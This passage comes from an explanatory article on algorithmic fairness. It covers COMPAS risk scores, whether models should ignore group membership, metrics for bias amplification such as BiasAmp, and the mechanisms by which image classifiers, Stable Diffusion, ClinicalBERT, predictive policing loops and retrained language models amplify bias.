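The harm from these errors depends on what officials do with the scores. Suppose a judge added a year in custody for every defendant rated medium or high risk. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in custody on average than White defendants. If a high score instead led to a place in a support programme, as it does with some risk scores, the same false positives would give Black defendants more help. The worrying errors would then be the missed cases, which were more common among White defendants.

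### Should a fair model ignore group membership?

Using a separate cut-off for each race means taking race into account, which many people think a fair system should never do. The simplest form of this view is that a model may not use a protected attribute as an input. Kusner and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness".

There is a serious case for a general policy of ignoring group membership. An individual should not pay more, or wait longer in jail, because of how other members of their group behaved. The rule is easy to state, and it doesn't require officials to decide which groups deserve special treatment. Federal law in the United States generally prohibits discrimination by race or sex. Wang and colleagues oppose a general policy of ignoring groups, but they acknowledge that American law has recently moved closer to one. They also concede that treating groups differently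 in the wrong situation is unfair and encourages people to see group differences as fixed.

Hardt and colleagues make the usual objection to deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs, which is that other features can still reveal it. Chest X-rays, for example, can reveal race. Deleting the attribute can also create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If it includes race in a linear model, it can separate the effect of aggression on car colour from the effect of race, and it no longer overcharges them.

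A defender of group-blindness can accept much of this example, since both sides want race to make no difference to the price. COMPAS is a harder case. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A test that accounts for sex would estimate women's risk more accurately, but it could also give a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. People who think defendants are owed accuracy will prefer that test, while people who think sex should never count against anyone will reject it.

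Wang and colleagues go further and argue that some questions can only be answered well by distinguishing between groups. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, and a shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee's baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Wang and colleagues found that a model that treated all groups alike could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, even though it would be wrong about the draft.

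They therefore built eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions on which a model should distinguish between groups and 1,000 on which it should not. "Difference awareness" is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group. "Contextual awareness" measures how well the model limits such distinctions to the questions that call for them. It is the number of correct answers in the first set divided by the sum of that number and the number of answers in the second set that wrongly single out a group. A model that picks the correct group 600 times and wrongly singles one out 200 times scores 600/1,000, or 0.6, on difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75, on contextual awareness.

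In late 2024 the team tested ten language models. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, sometimes on questions of fact. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny that either sex was. When instructed to pay more attention to group differences, the models also distinguished between groups where they should not.

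These results are strongest on factual questions. Someone who wants a bank to ignore race can still want a language model to know who is subject to the draft, because knowing a fact about a group is different from treating its members differently. But four of the eight benchmarks depend on contested values. In one, the model must say whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or White management analysts, and the answer marked correct is whichever group is underrepresented. Someone who believes in group-blindness would reject that answer key, so a low score would not convince them that the model was unfair. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the eight scores.

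## How is bias amplification measured?

Researchers measure bias amplification by comparing a model's outputs with its training data, so they do not need to agree on what a fair model would do. The result still depends on which outputs and which part of the data they compare.

### The first metric

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a metric that later researchers built on. Zhao and colleagues trained models on two collections of photographs, imSitu and MS-COCO. Each imSitu photograph is labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and the "agent" who performs it. MS-COCO photographs are labelled with the objects they contain, and the person's gender is taken from the captions. The models predicted the person's gender together with the activity or objects.

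Let $c(o,g)$ be the number of images in which an activity or object $o$ appears with gender $g$. The bias score is the share of $o$'s images that belong to that gender:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} c(o,g')}$$

Women were 66% of the agents in imSitu's cooking images, so $b(\text{cooking}, \text{woman}) = 0.66$. When the trained model labelled new images, women were 84% of the agents it predicted for cooking, an increase of 18 percentage points.

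To summarise a whole model, Zhao and colleagues averaged such changes. Write $b^*$ for the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ for the score in the predictions, $O$ for the set of activities or objects and $G$ for the set of genders. The mean bias amplification is

$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g \in G} \;\; \sum_{o \,:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \big[\tilde b(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\big].$$

With two genders, the measure takes the gender that holds more than half of an activity's training images and calculates how far its share rises in the model's predictions. The average rise was 5.0 points for imSitu's activities and 3.6 points for MS-COCO's objects. The rise was larger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 7.2 points among activities in which one gender held over 70% of the images. But fewer than half of the 212 activities showed any amplification, so the 5.0-point average comes from large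 increases in some of them.

The metric doesn't require correct labels for the new images, which makes it easy to use, but it assumes that these images have the same distribution as the training images. If women made up a larger share of the people cooking in the new images than in the training images, an accurate model would appear to amplify bias.

### Base rates and direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined the MS-COCO predictions and found that the metric could get the sign wrong. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, which is more than half, so the metric treated ovens as linked to men. But about 71% of the people in the dataset were men, so relative to their numbers, men appeared with ovens less often than women did. The model reduced the men's share by 10 points, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the metric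 recorded this as a reduction in bias.

The metric also combines two kinds of error. Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have been predicting keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or labelling people as men because they were near keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two and found that the error was in how the model predicted gender. It predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the images of men, less than the 0.32% expected from the training data, but it labelled 78% of the people pictured with keyboards as men.

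The model also predicted "man" too often overall, for 75.6% of images instead of 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off to make the totals match, average amplification on the old metric fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' constrained-inference remedy reduced it only to 0.021.

Their replacement, BiasAmp, gives each direction its own score. The score from attribute to task, written $A \to T$, measures how a person's group affects the prediction of something else. Let $A_a = 1$ if the person belongs to group $a$, let $T_t = 1$ if the image shows activity or object $t$, and let $\hat T_t$ be the model's prediction of $T_t$. Then

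$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A \to T} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|\,|\mathcal T|} \sum_{a,\,t} \big[\, y_{at}\,\Delta_{at} - (1 - y_{at})\,\Delta_{at} \,\big],$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal T|$ are the numbers of groups and tasks.

The term $\Delta_{at}$ is the change in how often the group gets the label:

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$$

The term $y_{at}$ gives the direction of the original link. It is 1 if the group and the task occur together in the training data more often than expected by chance, and 0 otherwise. The rate expected by chance is the group's share of the images multiplied by the task's share. A rise in predictions counts as amplification when $y_{at}$ is 1, and a fall counts when it is 0. The score from task to attribute, $T \to A$, swaps the roles and compares predictions of the person's group with the training data for each task.

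One of Wang and Russakovsky's examples, recast here as a dataset of people who are or are not painting, shows how much the two metrics can differ:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 90 | 30 |
| Painting, according to the labels | 30 (33%) | 20 (67%) |
| Painting, according to the model | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) |

Women are more likely than men to be painting, and the model exaggerates this as far as possible. The old metric notes that men are 30 of the 50 painters, a majority, and that their share falls to zero, so it gives a score of −0.6. For BiasAmp, men and painting occur together in 25% of the images, compared with 31% expected by chance, so $y = 0$ for men and $y = 1$ for women. The changes are $0 - 0.33 = -0.33$ for men and $1 - 0.67 = +0.33$ for women, and the score is

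$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.33 + 0.33\big] = +0.33.$$

For two groups and one task, this is half the change in the gap between the groups, which here grew from 33 to 100 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for students learning English, uses the full change. It subtracts the gap in high-score rates in the labelled data from the gap in the model's predictions.

An experiment by Wang and Russakovsky confirmed that direction matters in practice. They masked the people in MS-COCO images, which removed most clues to gender. The old metric rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if the masks had made the model more biased. But the $A \to T$ score fell from 0.001 to −0.005, because the model could no longer use a person's gender to predict the objects. The $T \to A$ score rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model now had to predict gender from the objects. A developer who doesn't need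 gender predictions can avoid $T \to A$ amplification by not making them.

Amplification scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting values, even when accuracy barely changes. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend reporting confidence intervals for fairness metrics. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 did not report any.

### What a score of zero means

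A score of zero means that the model copied the bias in its data, not that the bias is absent. If managers hired 20% of male applicants and 10% of equally qualified women, a model that recommends 20% of men and 10% of women has a BiasAmp of zero. For COMPAS, the criminal risk score, Wang and Russakovsky found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off, but a large racial gap in false-positive rates at every realistic one. They advise against treating low amplification as evidence of fairness when the labels are suspect, as arrest records are.

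An average of zero can also hide amplification, because increases for some tasks cancel decreases for others. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, avoid this by averaging the absolute size of each change. They also count combinations of attributes. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each skew towards men, but the two together skew towards women, who are often shown unloading laundry or dishes. A model can still learn such patterns when the data are balanced on each label separately. With absolute values, however, a model that weakens a stereotype can score as badly as one that strengthens it. Counting combinations also leaves fewer examples of each, and *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports that the variance of a multi-attribute metric became very large when the training data were extremely skewed.

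### Choosing a baseline

For some models, there are no correct answers to compare the outputs with. FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, might complete a sentence about a doctor with "he" or "she", and either would be grammatical. Wang and Russakovsky scored one set of its outputs against several baselines. The $T \to A$ score, for the effect of occupation on pronoun, was +0.137 against equal use of "he" and "she", +0.037 against English Wikipedia and −0.125 against US labour statistics. Only Wikipedia was part of the model's training text, so only that comparison is evidence about whether training amplified bias in the data.

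Studies of image generators often compare outputs with labour statistics and also call the result amplification. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that four versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion underrepresented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average relative to the US workforce. Women are 48% of American scientists but appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists. *BAFIS* (2026) tested different models and found no increase in gender bias relative to German labour statistics.

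Such figures show how far the pictures depart from a country's workforce, which may be what a user cares about, but not where the departure arose. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that a model may simply have replicated a skew in its training images. In that case a developer should look first at the data, not at the training method or how the model generates images.

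### Stable Diffusion and its captions

Comparing a model with its own training data can also mislead. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why a model trained to match its data would exaggerate the data's biases. They studied Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images and captions from LAION, a public collection.

For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. They then had the model generate 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A classifier judged whether each face looked male or female. If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training images and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, amplification for an occupation is

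$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

For engineers, women were 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so the amplification is $40 - 25 = 15$ points. The average over prompts and occupations, excluding occupations in which the majority gender switched, was 12.57 points.

However, about 60% of the captions mentioned gender, although none of the prompts did, and captions mentioned it more often when it was unexpected. They stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 25 of 100 pictured mechanics were women, removing the pictures whose captions state gender would leave 8 women and about 52 men, and the women's share would fall from 25% to 13%.

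Among the engineers in the training images, women were 40% of those whose captions stated gender and only 10% of those whose captions did not. Women were also 10% of the engineers in the generated images. When a user asks for "an engineer" without stating a gender, the model produces roughly the same mix as the training images whose captions leave gender out.

Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the measurement with more comparable training images:

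| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |

Matching captions by similarity removed other differences. For example, captions containing "president" often referred to the heads of companies and associations, while the model usually drew a national leader. The matched captions, like the model's images, were mostly about national leaders.

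The reverse test used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates amplification because many of those captions specified a gender, which the model drew correctly 98% of the time. With captions that did not specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

After both adjustments, amplification was still 8.72 points for the prompt "A portrait photo of" and 1.11 for "A photo of the face of". The remaining amplification was statistically significant for two of the four prompts. The similarity matching may also have removed too much, because the software that chose the captions can carry stereotypes of its own, as the paper acknowledges. Removing gendered captions avoids this problem and accounts for about a third of the original amplification.

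Someone who asks for an engineer still gets an image of a man nine times in ten, whatever the cause. But this finding about the cause suggests that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts could help.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that the data matter. The researchers labelled the people in a 400-million-image version of LAION and found that a straight-line fit to how often words and genders occurred together predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This does not rule out amplification, because a model that doubled every skew in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly.

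The settings used to generate images also affect the score. Roos and colleagues prompted one fixed version of Stable Diffusion with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps used to produce each picture. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. In smaller models trained on data with a known skew, changing such settings alone could turn bias amplification into bias reduction.

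### An audit of ClinicalBERT

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examines a language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a description such as "Black female" before "patient", and hid a word for the model to predict. The audit checked whether words such as "agitated" or "refused" became more or less likely than for a White man, and whether they were more or less common in the notes of patients of that race. In 21 of 32 statistically significant findings, the difference in the model's predictions was in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from amplification inside the model, and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

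Reversing a link found in the data is not amplification as Zhao and colleagues or Wang and Russakovsky use the term. The word "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. If the model had instead exaggerated the link tenfold, the audit would have counted that as agreement with the notes.

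The comparison is also imperfect because the word counts cover whole notes, grouped by the race in each patient's hospital record, while the model responded to a race written into the sentence. Doctors may mention race only in certain contexts, just as caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Soetan acknowledges that the counts ignore context and that such descriptions may be rare in the notes. The counts also combine men and women, while the model's predictions were for one sex at a time. ClinicalBERT was built from BERT, which had already been trained on general text including Wikipedia, so an association that contradicts the hospital notes could still have come from training data.

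Some of the counts are also very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 words. The rate for "agitated" was 4.38 for White patients, 4.62 for Black patients, 4.17 for Hispanic patients and zero for Asian patients. Judging by the steps between the published rates, adding or removing one occurrence in any minority group's notes would reverse that group's comparison with White patients. The result for "refused" is more robust, with rates of 15.38 for Black patients and 7.75 for White patients.

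The audit is good evidence that the model's predictions change with a patient's stated race and sex, which could matter in a hospital whatever the cause. To test for amplification, an auditor would have to check whether the differences in the model's predictions were larger than those in sentences where the doctors themselves had stated the patient's race.

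## Why do training and retraining amplify bias?

A model can amplify a bias even when it has learned every frequency in its training data correctly. The clinic's classifier did this with the unclear scans because its cut-off turned a modest difference in probability into a complete difference in treatment.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Women were 66% of the people cooking in the imSitu training photographs. Suppose the same is true of new photographs, and that a model can see the cook's gender in 40% of them and always gets these right. In the other 60% the cook is hidden, and the model has nothing to go on except the 66% figure. If it gives the likelier label, it will call every hidden cook a woman, and the share of women in its predictions will be

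$$0.4 \times 66\% + 0.6 \times 100\% = 86.4\%.$$

This policy labels $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.66$, or 79.6%, of the photographs correctly. The model could instead sample from its probabilities, labelling a random 66% of the hidden cooks as women. Its predictions would then contain 66% women, like the data, but its accuracy would fall to about 73%, because a random label is correct only $0.66^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 55\%$ of the time. A developer who wants the most accurate labels therefore has to accept the amplification.

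The 86.4% is close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues observed, but the example is too simple to explain their results. In the example, the women's share rises by 60% of the men's share, so the rise is largest when women have only a slight majority. Zhao and colleagues found larger rises where the data were more lopsided.

Most real photographs are neither perfectly clear nor useless. Leino, Fredrikson and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what the most accurate possible classifier does with partial clues. Let $p$ be the share of the commoner class. Suppose the clues follow a bell curve in each class, and let $D$ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The classifier then predicts the commoner class with probability

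$$p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{D}{2}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{D}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are equally common, there is no amplification. With $D = 1$, a class that makes up 55% of the data gets 59% of the predictions, and one that makes up 75% gets 89%, so amplification now grows with the imbalance, as Zhao and colleagues found. With weaker clues, $D = 0.5$, the 75% class gets 99% of the predictions. The classifier is then right about 75% of the time, hardly more often than if it had ignored the clues.

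Leino and colleagues count over-predicting any class as bias amplification, whether or not the class is a social group. When the class is a person's gender, this is the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured. Removing this kind of bias amplification always makes the predictions less accurate.

### Too much weight on weak clues

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that makes models less accurate. Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss. When examples are scarce, a model trained this way tends to give too much weight to features that only weakly predict the correct output.

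Giving weak clues too much weight can bias a model's predictions when most of those clues point the same way. Suppose a model predicts gender from photographs of faces. Long hair, eyeliner, necklaces, handbags and smiles might each be slightly more common among the women, while only a few clues, such as neckties and moustaches, point towards men. If the model gives every weak clue a little too much weight, it will predict "woman" too often, even if half the training photographs show men.

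To test this, Leino and colleagues generated data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong clue, and one class also had 1,000 weak clues pointing to it. The best possible classifier would predict each class half the time, but one trained by gradient descent on 100 examples predicted the class with the weak clues about 74% of the time. In similar tests, the excess weight on the weak clues shrank as the training set grew. One type of classifier showed the usual bias when trained by gradient descent but little bias when trained by a different method, which suggests that gradient descent caused the bias.

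Removing weak clues from trained models gave further evidence that these clues can amplify bias. One network that judged whether celebrities' faces were "attractive" predicted one answer 7.7 percentage points too often. Removing its less influential features cut the excess to 0.2 points and slightly raised accuracy. On a prostate dataset with 102 examples and almost 6,000 features, the excess fell from 47 points to 10, and accuracy rose from barely above chance to 90%. The method had almost no effect on a similar colon dataset, so weak clues do not explain every case.

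### When the group is easier to recognise than the answer

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used invented groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, because researchers can't control how strongly a group is linked to a label, or how visible the group is, in photographs of real people. They took standard collections of small images, including one of clothes and one of everyday objects and animals, and randomly sorted the categories into a "positive" and a "negative" class. They inverted the colours of some images, as in a photographic negative, and treated the inverted and normal images as two groups. Inversion is unrelated to what an image shows, and a network can detect it almost perfectly.

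To create a bias, they inverted a share $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$ of the positive images and $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ of the negative ones. At $\epsilon = 0$, inversion carries no information about the class. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, a difference of $2\epsilon$, or 60 percentage points. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, inversion fully determines the class. For each setting, they trained networks on 20 random sortings of the categories and calculated the $A \to T$ score of Wang and Russakovsky's BiasAmp on new images.

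The networks consistently amplified bias when the data was partly biased, and usually amplified it more as the bias in the data grew. They did not amplify bias when the data had none. On the clothing images, they also did not amplify a complete bias, since it could not get any stronger.

Hall and colleagues then varied the size of the network, from 8 to 110 layers and from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits what a network can learn. Each time, amplification was high for the most limited networks, fell as capacity grew, and then rose again. Hall and colleagues suggest that a limited network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a powerful network can learn to recognise the objects but also uses inversion to make its predictions more confident.

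A weight decay of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ gave the highest accuracy, while $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly three times as strong, gave the least bias amplification. A developer who tunes for accuracy alone may therefore get more amplification than necessary. Tuning for both requires knowing which group each test example belongs to, which developers may not know.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect. As the researchers increased it from a tenth of the dataset to the whole, accuracy rose steadily, but amplification rose and then fell. They suspect that networks trained on very little data learned accidental patterns and missed the real bias, so the networks could not amplify it.

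Amplification also changed during training. Early on, the networks learned to classify images whose class was the usual one for their group, but got most of the others wrong. Amplification was therefore strong at first, declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the object the group, the networks weakened the bias early in training.

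The swap suggested that amplification depends on whether the group or the class is easier to recognise. The researchers tested this directly by laying one photograph, which determined the class, over another, which determined the group, and varying how faint each was. When the group photograph was hard to see, the networks weakened the bias. Amplification began to rise once the group photograph was more prominent than the class photograph, and it became positive as the class photograph faded further.

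The likeliest-answer effect can explain this. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, 80% of the inverted images are negative. Suppose a network can't recognise the object in a quarter of the images but can always detect whether the colours are inverted. It will classify all of the unclear inverted images as negative, so the negative share of its predictions for inverted images will be $0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 100\% = 85\%$. If the objects are clear, the network doesn't need to use the inversion to classify them.

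Chest X-rays may be a real case where a patient's group is easier to recognise than the diagnosis. Classifiers can identify a patient's sex from them more reliably than Zech and colleagues' network could detect pneumonia at a new hospital. Hall and colleagues studied only image classifiers with two classes and two groups, so they did not test whether the V shape appears in language models.

### Small groups and shared models

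In empirical risk minimisation, a group that supplies 1% of the examples makes up only 1% of the weight in the average loss. *BRIDGE the Gap* uses this to explain bias amplification in the scoring of a California science test. Top-scoring answers by students still learning English were less than 1% of all answers, so a model learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students. It may then treat those other students' phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge.

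The researchers trained scoring models for five questions, on roughly 1,400 answers each. Every model widened the gap in top-score rates between English learners and other students, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores. A shortage of top-scoring answers by English learners in the training data could be a cause. Adding twenty more genuine ones reduced the amplification on three questions, made almost no difference on another and slightly increased it on the last. The shortage is probably part of the explanation, but this test doesn't show how large a part.

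Groups of equal size can also fare unequally. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare a single model $\hat f$, trained on two groups together, with separate models $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$, each trained on one group. Let $R_s(f)$ be the average squared error of model $f$ on group $s$. The expected gap is the difference in error between the separate models, and the observed gap is the difference between the groups under the shared one:

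$$\text{EDD} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f_2) - \mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f_1)\big|, \qquad \text{ODD} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}R_2(\hat f) - \mathbb{E}R_1(\hat f)\big|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible training sets. Bias is amplified when the ratio $\text{ADD} = \text{ODD}/\text{EDD}$ exceeds 1. This ratio is based on how accurate the model is for each group, while BiasAmp is based on how often each group gets a particular label.

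A small example shows how amplification can occur with balanced groups. Suppose a model predicts $y$ from one measurement $x$, and the true relation is $y = x$ in Group 1 and $y = 2x$ in Group 2. The groups are the same size and $x$ averages zero in both, but its variance is 2 in Group 1 and 1 in Group 2. Separate models learn the two slopes almost exactly, with errors of, say, 0.01 and 0.02. A shared model has to use one slope for both groups, and the slope with the lowest average loss is $\tfrac43$. This is closer to Group 1's slope because Group 1 has more extreme values of $x$.

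| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with separate models | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Error with a shared model | $2 \times (\tfrac13)^2 = 0.22$ | $1 \times (\tfrac23)^2 = 0.44$ | 0.22 |

The ratio is 22, and collecting more data from both groups would not close the observed gap.

Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for these errors in a linear model with an adjustable number of parameters, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. Errors tend to peak when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. At that size, it can only just fit every example, including the noise. With 10,000 examples split evenly between two groups, the separate models reach this point at 5,000 parameters and the shared model at 10,000. If the data have more features than examples, the ratio falls below 1 near 5,000 parameters and peaks near 10,000, so the same balanced data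 can lead to less or more bias depending on the size of the model.

In Subramonian and colleagues' linear model, longer training generally increased amplification when there were more parameters than examples. When there were fewer, it reduced the gap below what separate models would give. Hall and colleagues' networks instead amplified bias most at the start of training. The results are hard to compare because the two teams measured different things and Subramonian and colleagues simulated longer training by weakening a penalty. Together, they give a developer no general reason to prefer stopping early or training longer.

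A shared model can also help the group that is worse off. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained on each colour separately had very different error rates. A network trained on both had similar error rates for the two colours, because it could learn the shapes of green digits from the better-labelled red ones. Both groups followed the same rule in this experiment, unlike those in the example with two slopes.

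### Settings in an image generator

Image generators sample their outputs, so they don't have to produce the most likely picture every time. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears, and different noise leads to a different picture. But Roos and colleagues found that the settings for this process can make the most common kind of picture even more common.

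One of these settings is the guidance scale, $w$, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the model calculates one correction that takes account of the prompt, $s_{\text{prompt}}$, and one that ignores it, $s_{\text{none}}$. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$s = s_{\text{prompt}} + w\,(s_{\text{prompt}} - s_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose a model learns to draw zeros and ones from data in which 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. Because red is typical of zeros, guidance pushes the model towards drawing zeros in red. In an idealised case where the noisy picture shows a colour but no shape yet, a guidance scale of 1 would raise the share of zeros that are red from 90% to $0.9^2/(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)$, or about 99%.

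In experiments with coloured digits and with faces, Roos and colleagues found that bias rose with the guidance scale. It could be weaker than in the training data at low settings and was stronger at high ones. In some types of generator, bias also rose with the number of steps. They suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors early on, which make the pictures more varied.

Some generators also add fresh noise while producing a picture. Adding more noise increased bias, but only during a middle stage of generation. Roos and colleagues suspect that features such as colour or gender form at this stage. Most routes lead to the common kind of picture, so random noise is more likely to move a picture onto one of these routes than off it.

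When Stable Diffusion generated pictures of lawyers, adding more steps soon stopped improving an automatic quality score but kept raising the share of men. A developer could therefore use fewer steps and lose little quality, but this would reduce the bias only slightly, because nearly all of the lawyers were men at every setting.

### Police patrols that follow the records

The training data stayed fixed in all of these experiments, but many systems learn from data their own decisions helped produce. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police discover more crime in the places they patrol.

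*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, a city has one patrol and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the patrol to the matching district. Another ball of that colour goes into the urn if the patrol discovers a crime, while any crime in the other district goes unrecorded.

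Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a visit leads to the discovery of a crime. The probability that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}.$$

If the patrol visited both districts equally often, the probability would be $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$. With the loop, the probability also depends on $n_A$ and $n_B$, so a district with more past records gets more new ones even if it has no more crime than the other.

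If the two districts have the same crime rate, they should get equal shares of the patrols. Instead, A's share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A will get 60% of the patrols on average in the long run, even if its longer record was due entirely to heavier policing in the past.

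A slight difference in crime between two neighbourhoods can eventually send nearly all patrols to one of them. Suppose a visit leads to a discovery 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their days in B. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols are instead allocated in proportion to past discoveries, B's share will approach 100%. The number of discoveries in B grows roughly as the 1.1th power of the number in A, so the ratio between them keeps increasing.

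This result describes the very long run. With 100 balls of each colour at the start, it would typically take trillions of recorded crimes for B to receive 90% of the patrols. The effect is much faster if the districts differ more and the system discards old records, as real policing software often does.

Ensign and colleagues simulated such a case with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. Based on these estimates, the first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn started with 609 past incidents from that district and 379 from the other, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the first district.

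Residents also report crimes, including where police aren't patrolling. If reports and police discoveries carried equal weight, B's share in the 10% and 11% example would settle at 53.6% by Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52.4%. With the Oakland estimates, the first district would get about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, whether or not police are nearby.

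The researchers also tested a correction. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes that police discover there. With this rule, the urn model converged to the true ratio of crime between the districts. They also applied the rule to PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities had used. In simulations, PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run without the correction but stayed around the right level with it. The correction may fail if police discover a larger share of crimes in one district than in another. This evidence comes from models and simulations, so it shows how a loop can arise but not how much one has distorted patrols in any city.

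### Language models trained on their own writing

Language models can enter a similar loop, because people publish text written by models and developers collect it to train new ones. A model writes by repeatedly sampling the next token (a word or part of a word) according to its estimated probabilities. A "temperature" $T$ raises the odds of one token against another to the power $1/T$, and developers often set it below 1, which favours the likelier tokens.

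Suppose a model must refer to a cook as "she" or "he" and gives "she" a probability of 66%. At a temperature of 0.9, it will write "she" 67.6% of the time. If each subsequent model learns the exact frequency in the previous model's output and writes at the same temperature, the fifth model will write "she" about 75% of the time.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for such an effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They first trained it further on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round. They repeated this for five rounds at a temperature of 0.9.

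They generated the text in two ways. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, writing about half of the text. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. They also compared training the same model in every round with restarting from an earlier version each time. As a control, they trained a model repeatedly on the original human biographies.

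To measure bias, they gave each model real biographies it had not seen and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$, they subtracted the accuracy for women from the accuracy for men. The overall gap is the root mean square of these differences:

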